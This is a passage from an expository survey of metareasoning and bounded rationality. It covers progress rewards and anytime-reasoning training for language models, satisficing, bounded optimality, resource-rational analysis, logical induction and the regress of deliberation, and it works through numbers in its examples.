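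The chance of success also depends on who continues the reasoning. An expert who always solves the problem and a beginner who always fails each have the same chance after a good step as after a bad one. The paper therefore measures progress with a separate model, called a prover, and works out which provers are suitable. Searching for answers with the resulting scores was over 8 percent more accurate than searching with an outcome reward model, and used computing power 1.5 to 5 times more efficiently. Since outcome models score only complete answers, this comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from measuring progress and how much from simply scoring individual steps.

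A measure of progress does not by itself tell a model when to stop. *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) applies Russell and Wefald's idea to this problem. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025) gives the reward that the training uses, for a question x, a chain of reasoning z and the correct answer y:

reward = ln P(y | x, z) − ln P(y | x) − γ × (number of tokens in z)

The first two terms measure how much the chain raises the log probability the model gives the correct answer, and γ is the penalty per token. Suppose γ is 0.005. A chain of 200 tokens that raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.8 gets a reward of 1.39 − 1.00 = 0.39. One that raises it from 0.90 to 0.99 gains only 0.095, which is less than the 0.10 penalty for 20 tokens. Models trained this way write shorter chains for easier problems and longer ones for harder problems. Because the reward covers the whole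 chain, an early step can offset its penalty by making useful later steps possible.

However, the logarithm is a questionable measure of usefulness. Raising the probability of a correct answer from 0.001 to 0.01 increases its logarithm by 2.30, while raising it from 0.2 to 0.8 increases it by only 1.39. For someone who benefits only from a correct answer, the expected benefit rises by 0.009 in the first case and 0.60 in the second. The reward therefore encourages long chains on some problems the model will almost certainly still get wrong.

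A fixed penalty per token suits a user for whom every moment of delay is equally bad. *Optimizing Anytime Reasoning via Budget Relative Policy Optimization* (2025) covers a user who may stop the reasoning at a point not known in advance. Its training method weights a model's performance at each possible token limit by the probability of that limit. One version counts only the largest limit, another treats all limits as equally likely, and a third makes each limit's probability proportional to its size.

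The choice of weights determines whether preparatory steps are worthwhile. As an illustration, take one model that answers quickly and another that spends its early tokens on preparation, with these shares of correct answers:

| | 1,000 tokens | 2,000 | 3,000 | 4,000 | Equal weights | Proportional weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick model | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.400 | 0.425 |
| Preparing model | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.375 | 0.480 |

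The quick model is better if all four limits are equally likely, and the preparing model is better with proportional weights or if only the largest limit counts. The preparing model's early steps are the same in each case, but their value depends on how likely the model is to reach the later steps.

The experiments compared the three versions with GRPO, a common training method that scores each attempt against other attempts at the same question. The results are averages over 320 chains of reasoning per question for problems from AMC and AIME, two American mathematics competitions, and over 80 for the other test sets. All three versions beat GRPO by a large margin. The version with equal weights did best at small limits, and the three were about equally good at large limits. Training a model to give good early answers therefore seems to have reduced its final accuracy only slightly, if at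 all.

But the version that counted only the largest limit also beat GRPO at every limit, although GRPO has the same aim. The paper attributes this to other changes in the training, including one that reduces random variation. So much of the advantage over GRPO doesn't come from valuing early answers, and comparing the three versions gives better evidence of what the weights do. Answers to competition problems are either right or wrong, so these tests can't show how such training would affect tasks where a rough answer is worth something.

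## Theories of rationality for limited agents

The stopping rules in the last two sections assume that a limited agent should aim for the highest expected utility after subtracting the utility it loses by computing. Several theories of rationality propose other aims, and they differ in what an agent must know about its partial results.

Theories of rationality for limited agents all depart from the ideal of maximizing expected utility, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* gives as the standard model of a perfectly rational person. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon objected that such a person must attach a definite pay-off to every possible outcome and rank all the pay-offs. He found no evidence that people do this, or could, in choices that are at all complex.

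### Satisficing

Simon's alternative, which he later named satisficing, replaces the scale of pay-offs with two values, 1 for a satisfactory outcome and 0 for an unsatisfactory one. The aspiration level is the dividing line between them. The agent first looks for a set of satisfactory outcomes, then for an action whose possible outcomes all belong to that set.

This can greatly shorten a search. Simon estimated that a chess position in the middle of a game has about 10²⁴ possible continuations over the next sixteen moves, eight by each player. By looking only for moves that led to clearly won positions, he needed to examine fewer than 100 lines in each of two positions he tried.

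A satisficer therefore needs only a yes-or-no measure of partial results. A doctor could decide to accept any estimate known to be within 0.05 of the exact probability, and stop the program once it produces one. She would not need to know how fast the estimate is improving or how much harm another second of delay would do.

One objection to scoring results only as satisfactory or unsatisfactory is that some satisfactory results are better than others. In Simon's example, someone selling a house regards any price above $15,000 as satisfactory. Offers of $16,000 and $25,000 score the same, though any seller would prefer the second. Simon replies that the seller may never have to choose between them, because offers may arrive one at a time and the seller may have to answer each before the next arrives. He adds that two values can be a good approximation if further increases in price matter less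 and less to the seller.

The first reply leaves the seller with the problem of choosing the acceptance price. Suppose each offer is equally likely to be anything from $10,000 to $20,000, and waiting for another offer costs c dollars. The best acceptance price r is the one at which the expected gain from one more offer equals the cost of waiting for it:

(20,000 − r)² / 20,000 = c

If waiting costs $1,250, the best acceptance price is $15,000. If it costs $200, the best price is $18,000, and a seller who still accepts any offer of at least $15,000 averages $17,100 after costs instead of $18,000. A seller can search using only a yes-or-no test of each offer, but choosing a good acceptance price requires measuring gains and costs on the same scale.

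A seller who doesn't know the range of offers can't do this calculation. They can still guess at an acceptable price, lower it after a run of poor offers and raise it if good ones come easily. But the definition of satisficing doesn't limit how much they might lose while they adjust. Horvitz made this complaint in 1987, warning that simple satisficing methods may fall far short of what a more careful analysis would achieve, especially when the stakes are high.

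### Type I and type II rationality

I. J. Good distinguished two types of rationality while keeping the aim of maximizing utility. Horvitz summarizes type I as inference that is consistent with the axioms of decision theory, regardless of the resources it uses, and type II as rationality that takes those resources into account. Simon similarly distinguished "substantive" from "procedural" rationality.

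Doyle illustrates the difference with an agent that can either calculate the best choice or flip a coin. With unlimited time, flipping the coin is irrational, because it may give the wrong answer and the calculation won't. Now suppose that a correct answer is worth 1 if it arrives in time, that late and wrong answers are worth 0, and that the calculation takes a minute. The coin has an expected worth of 0.5, so flipping it is the type II rational choice if the chance of a deadline within that minute is more than one-half.

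Type II rationality can also permit contradictory beliefs. Doyle points out that it may not be rational to remove an inconsistency if finding it would take too long. Someone whose probabilities add up to 1.10 has made a mistake by the type I standard, but may have been right not to look for it.

A type II rational agent has to measure the gains from partial results on the same utility scale as the utility lost by computing. One way to do this is to use the expected value of computation. But Good's distinction doesn't specify how well the agent must balance these gains and losses. Doyle's view is demanding: the agent must choose rationally which inferences to make, by which methods and for how long. Those choices also take computation, which leads to the regress discussed below.

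### Bounded optimality

Another approach is to judge the whole program instead of its separate steps. Horvitz introduced the term "bounded optimality" in 1987 for getting the most utility from computation, given assumptions about the problems expected and the resources available for reasoning.

Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian made the idea precise in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995). Let M be a machine, E the environment in which it works, and V(l, M, E) the expected utility of what the agent does when program l runs on M. A program is bounded optimal if no other program that can run on M does better:

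l* = argmax over l of V(l, M, E)

A machine with finite memory can hold only finitely many programs, so at least one of them must be the best. The standard of running the best program is therefore always achievable, whereas perfect rationality often isn't.

As an illustration, suppose a hospital can choose among three programs, which achieve these average utilities after the cost of delay:

| Program | Simple cases | Difficult cases | 80% simple | 40% simple |
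|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acts at once | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Always finishes the calculation | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Estimates when to stop | 0.88 | 0.62 | 0.83 | 0.72 |

The third program is the best if 80 percent of the cases are simple, and the second is the best if only 40 percent are. On a much faster machine, finishing the calculation might be best for either mix. The comparison uses only the results of the programs' actions, so no one needs to estimate the worth of a partial result while a program runs. The third program may make such estimates internally, but it could still be the best even if they were quite wrong.

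Averaging like this assumes that the cases don't affect one another. Horvitz made the same assumption in his independent-challenge model, and wrote in 1990 that it is often invalid. For instance, the time a program spends on one patient also affects another patient who has to wait.

The greater difficulty is finding the best program. A program is bounded optimal if no other program could do better with the same resources, and proofs of this are rare. Horvitz therefore suggested comparing agents that are limited to a known set of strategies. He also warned that checking for optimality while a problem still needs an answer may use enough resources to lower the value of that answer, so designers would have to do most of the checking beforehand.

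Russell and Subramanian relaxed the standard instead. A program is asymptotically bounded optimal if, for some constant k, running it on a machine k times as fast does at least as well on all sufficiently complex problems as running any program on the original machine. A designer can meet this standard without finding the exact optimum. But the definition puts no limit on k, and a program that needs a machine a thousand times as fast may be of little use to someone who owns the original one.

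Bounded optimality also permits odd behaviour in individual cases. The best program for a hospital's usual patients may treat a very rare kind of patient badly if handling that kind correctly would slow down all the other decisions. Defenders can reply that any program with limited time must do badly somewhere, and that it should do so where the expected loss is smallest. This reply justifies the program's average performance, but it gives staff no guidance when they recognize that a patient is one of the exceptions.

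### Decision theory with costly computation

*Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents* (Joseph Halpern, Rafael Pass and Lior Seeman, 2014) describes an approach in which the agent chooses among programs instead of actions. The agent's utility depends on the state of the world, the program's input and output, and the complexity of the computation, such as its running time. The best program is the one with the highest expected utility.

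Unlike Horvitz's formula, this doesn't require the cost of computing to be separable from the worth of the result. That suits the respirator case, where delay harms the patient only if she is failing. The agent needs a utility for each combination of output and cost but, as with bounded optimality, it doesn't need a measure of the program's intermediate states.

Halpern, Pass and Seeman use the approach to explain why people give more weight to evidence they hear early. In a simplified case, a juror has five independent reports, each of which is right with probability 0.8, and starts with no view on the defendant's guilt. A correct verdict is worth 1, and reading each report subtracts 0.02. If the first two reports point to guilt, the probability of guilt is 16/17, or about 0.94. The verdict would now change only if all three remaining reports pointed to innocence. The chance of that is less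 than 4 percent, and changing the verdict would then raise its expected worth by 0.6, so the remaining reports are together worth about 0.023.

The juror would probably stop after one more report, because a single report pointing to guilt would rule out a change of verdict. But the expected number of further reports is about 1.3, and the penalty for reading them would be 0.026, so the juror should stop after the first two.

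If the other three reports all point to innocence, someone who reads the whole file will conclude that the defendant is probably innocent. If the reports were in the opposite order, a juror following the same policy would read two that point to innocence and stop. Two jurors can therefore reach opposite verdicts from the same file, even though each follows the best policy given the effort reading takes them.

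The theory doesn't account for the computation needed to choose the program. Finding the juror's stopping rule took a short calculation, but in a realistic case it could take longer than reading the file. If we treat facts about how a program will behave, such as its running time, as part of the unknown state of the world, the agent needs probabilities for these facts, even though many of the facts follow logically from the program and its input.

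### Resource-rational analysis

Psychologists use optima of this kind to explain how people think. Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths set out the method in *Resource-rational analysis* (2020). The researcher first describes the problem that some mental ability solves, then proposes a set of procedures that the brain could carry out and what each would cost. The prediction is the procedure h with the highest value of

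E[utility of the result] − E[cost of the computation]

The researcher compares this prediction with what people do, revises the assumptions if the two don't match, and repeats the analysis. Horvitz had similarly suggested in his dissertation that some human heuristics may be approximate solutions to the problem of acting with limited resources.

One application concerns anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to stay too close to the number they start from. Suppose someone begins 40 units from the correct answer, each mental adjustment halves the remaining error, and the effort of each adjustment is as bad as 3 units of error. The first three adjustments remove 20, 10 and 5 units. A fourth would remove only 2.5, so the person should stop while still 5 units off. If the effort is as bad as 6 units of error instead, they should stop after two adjustments, 10 units off. By this analysis,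 anchoring should get stronger as the penalty for taking time rises and weaker as the penalty for errors rises. In 2018 Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues reported experiments in which anchoring changed in these directions.

Resource-rational analysis requires the researcher to know the utilities and the resources that computation uses, but the person being studied need not calculate with either. Evolution or practice might have produced a good procedure without anyone comparing it with the alternatives.

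The main worry is that the method could explain anything. Doyle notes that economic theory can rationalize essentially any behaviour, because some set of preferences will always fit it. A researcher who may also choose the costs and the available procedures has even more freedom. The best reply is to fix the costs in one experiment and predict behaviour in another. The anchoring studies did this in part by changing what time and errors were worth. Where no one can measure the cost of a mental step independently, a good fit is much weaker evidence that people are using their resources well.

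### Uncertainty about what logic has already fixed

Type II rationality and the expected value of computation face a difficulty that also arises in the foundations of probability. Coherence requires an agent to give probability 1 to anything that follows from what it is certain of. The program in intensive care has the whole network and all the observations in its memory, and the exact answer follows from them by arithmetic. If that answer is 0.57, a coherent program must already be certain that it is 0.57.

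Computing would then always have zero value, even before counting the resources it uses, because finishing the calculation could never change the agent's choice. The earlier figure of 0.014 relied on beliefs spread from 0.3 to 0.9, which no coherent agent with that network could hold.

The statistician Leonard Savage described the problem in 1967. Someone who has to bet on a remote digit of π would need to compute the digit to comply fully with the theory, even if the computation cost more than the prize.

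Good responded by allowing what he called dynamic probabilities, which can change through thinking alone. Chess was one of his main examples. The rules determine whether a position is won, lost or drawn with perfect play, but a player who examines more lines may reasonably become more confident that it is won. Simon similarly noted that a position may be objectively won while the player can classify it only as "won or drawn". The expected value of computation requires dynamic probabilities, but the concept of dynamic probability alone doesn't determine which probabilities are reasonable, or how much they should change after a given amount of thought.

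Ian Hacking went further in *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability* (1967) by weakening the axioms. The usual theory gives a statement probability 1 if it is logically necessary, whereas Hacking's version depends on what the person knows. For example, the probability that one or the other of two statements is true must equal the sum of their probabilities only if the person knows that the statements exclude each other. Working out a proof can then change someone's probabilities, just as reading a thermometer can.

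This makes the uncertainty about φ legitimate, but it also permits very different probabilities for the same statement. Suppose someone knows the rules of arithmetic but hasn't multiplied 17 by 23. Hacking's axioms allow them to give the statement "17 × 23 = 391" a probability of 0.99 or 0.01. The expected value of computation could be large or small depending on which probability they choose, and neither would be a mistake under the theory.

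In practice, the figures can come from experience with similar problems, as a performance profile does. If the exact answer fell below the threshold in 27 of 100 earlier cases with the same bounds, 0.27 is a sensible probability for the next one. The user is then uncertain about which kind of case has come up, which is ordinary uncertainty about the world. But the same case belongs to many groups, such as all patients with these bounds or only those of the same age. The frequency may differ between these groups, so someone has to choose which group to use.

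### Logical induction

*Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, Andrew Critch, Nate Soares and Jessica Taylor, gives a general standard for beliefs about mathematical statements. It treats probabilities as prices in a market that runs forever. Each day, the reasoner sets prices between 0 and 1 for tickets on these statements, and a ticket pays 1 if its statement is true. Meanwhile, a slow and reliable process adds proved statements to a list.

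A trader is a strategy for buying and selling tickets in response to the prices. It exploits the market if the possible values of its holdings, judged by what the list hasn't yet ruled out, have a lower limit but no upper limit, so that it risks a limited loss for an unlimited gain. The prices meet the logical induction criterion if no trader computable in polynomial time exploits the market.

Suppose the reasoner always charges 0.30 for a ticket that pays 1 if the next digit of π is even, and each digit becomes known before the following day. If about half the digits are even, a trader who buys one ticket a day gains 0.20 a day on average. The trader's winnings grow without limit while its losses stay bounded, so these prices fail the criterion. A reasoner that meets the criterion has to move the price towards 0.50, unless some fast method can predict the digits.

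Garrabrant and colleagues give an algorithm that meets the criterion and prove that any reasoner meeting it has many good properties in the long run. For example, such a reasoner learns to trust a pattern of true statements before it has proofs of them. If a fast program can list theorems endlessly, one per day, the price the reasoner gives each theorem on its day approaches 1 as the list goes on, even if proving the theorems takes much longer.

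These results guarantee very little about any particular day. Changing the prices on finitely many days does not affect whether the market meets the criterion, so a reasoner could set absurd prices for the first billion days and still meet it if the later prices are good enough. The algorithm is also far too slow to use. The theory therefore gives no figure to someone deciding whether to spend 30 more seconds on a patient's network, and no guarantee about a figure obtained in some other way.

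*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023), by Caspar Oesterheld, Abram Demski and Vincent Conitzer, applies a similar idea directly to choices. Its agent faces an endless series of decisions, which may include bets on remote digits of π. A hypothesis recommends an option in each decision and promises a certain reward for taking it. The agent must keep testing every efficiently computable hypothesis that promises more than the agent expects, and may reject one only if the rewards fall short of what it promised. In the long run, the agent must also not overestimate its rewards on average. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that such an agent learns to value a lottery at its expected reward, even if the outcomes come from a calculation that only looks random.

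Here the agent measures success by the rewards it actually receives, so it needs neither the exact answer nor a probability for every mathematical statement. But the guarantees again concern the long run. Because the agent keeps testing hypotheses, it will sometimes follow one that turns out to be bad. The loss is small over a long series of bets but may be disastrous in a one-time decision.

### The regress of deliberation

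The other foundational difficulty is the regress that threatened Protos's estimates. Set out in full, the argument runs as follows:

1. A rational agent carries out a computation only if it has first judged that the computation is worth its cost.
2. Making that judgement is also a computation, and it has a cost.
3. The agent must therefore first judge whether making the judgement is worthwhile, and before that whether this further judgement is worthwhile, and so on without end.
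4. No limited agent can complete an endless series of judgements.

It follows that no limited agent can compute rationally.

Horvitz traces the worry to two assumptions. The first is that a program that controls another must represent most of the other's problem, and so must be as complex and need the same kind of control. He replies that the controlling program can be far simpler, as it is in Protos. The second is that the choice at the lowest level is very sensitive to small errors at higher levels. Horvitz believes such sensitivity is the exception, and he found none in the models he built.

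He also compares a tower of judgements to an infinite series whose first few terms come close to the total. If the main computation takes ten seconds and each level of control takes a tenth as long as the one below it, all the levels together take about 11.1 seconds. But that total covers infinitely many judgements, and no real computer can go on making each judgement ten times as fast as the last. In practice the agent has to stop at some level and follow a rule that it hasn't evaluated.

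Horvitz and Breese (1990), in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, show how this can work with three levels. The bottom level solves the problem. The middle level plans the solution so that the bottom level can work faster. The top level divides the time between the two, using a formula that always takes the same short time. One of their models adds planning to Horvitz's example of an algorithm that improves more and more slowly. The total utility is

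1 − e^(−K·tₑ) − c × (tₑ + tₘ + tₘₘ)

where tₑ is the time spent solving the problem, tₘ the time spent planning and tₘₘ the fixed time for the top level. K and c are again the speed of improvement and the cost of each second. With K = 0.1, c = 0.04, tₘₘ = 0.01 and no planning, they find that the agent should compute for 9.16 seconds, for a total of 0.23.

If each second of planning raises K by 0.1, the best division is about 4.0 seconds of planning and 5.0 seconds of solving, and the total rises to 0.56. The middle level then takes nearly half the time, so control should not always be brief compared with the work it controls. But the top level still takes only a hundredth of a second. If each second of planning raised K by less than about 0.011, the agent should do no planning.

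Horvitz's reply therefore gives up the first premise for the highest level, where the agent uses the formula without first judging that doing so is worthwhile. He notes that any such system relies on an implicit decision that the formula's benefits outweigh the computation it requires. His reply gives good reason to think that one or two simple levels can capture most of the gain. But the evidence comes from models in which someone already knew how fast the result improves and how much value is lost through delay. If an agent has to learn these figures while it works, the top level may be slow and unreliable.

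In 1989 Barton Lipman instead analysed the infinite tower mathematically. Doyle summarizes the result as showing that such towers are equivalent to decisions at the bottom level, though these decisions may be enormous or even uncomputable. This removes the paradox of an endless tower, but it gives a limited agent no way to find the right decision. Doyle himself suggests that stopping at one level in effect makes the decisions for all the levels above it. One can then call the stopping point rational if the agent would still endorse it given its later beliefs and preferences. But an agent that stopped too early may endorse its choice only because it never learned what more thought would have revealed.

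Bounded optimality does not require a program to judge its own computations at any level. A program is rational if no other program would do better on the same machine. Doyle makes a similar point about choice in general. The theory requires an agent to choose the best option but not to calculate that it is the best, so a traveller who copies a better-informed companion may be choosing rationally. Similarly, a program that follows a fixed rule for stopping can be bounded optimal.

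This stops the regress for the program, but the designer still has to find the program, which takes time. The designer can think for much longer than the program can, because the design work is spread over many decisions. A hundred hours of design work for a program that makes a million decisions is 0.36 seconds per decision. But the designer also has to decide when to stop looking for a better program, usually without knowing how good the best one is.
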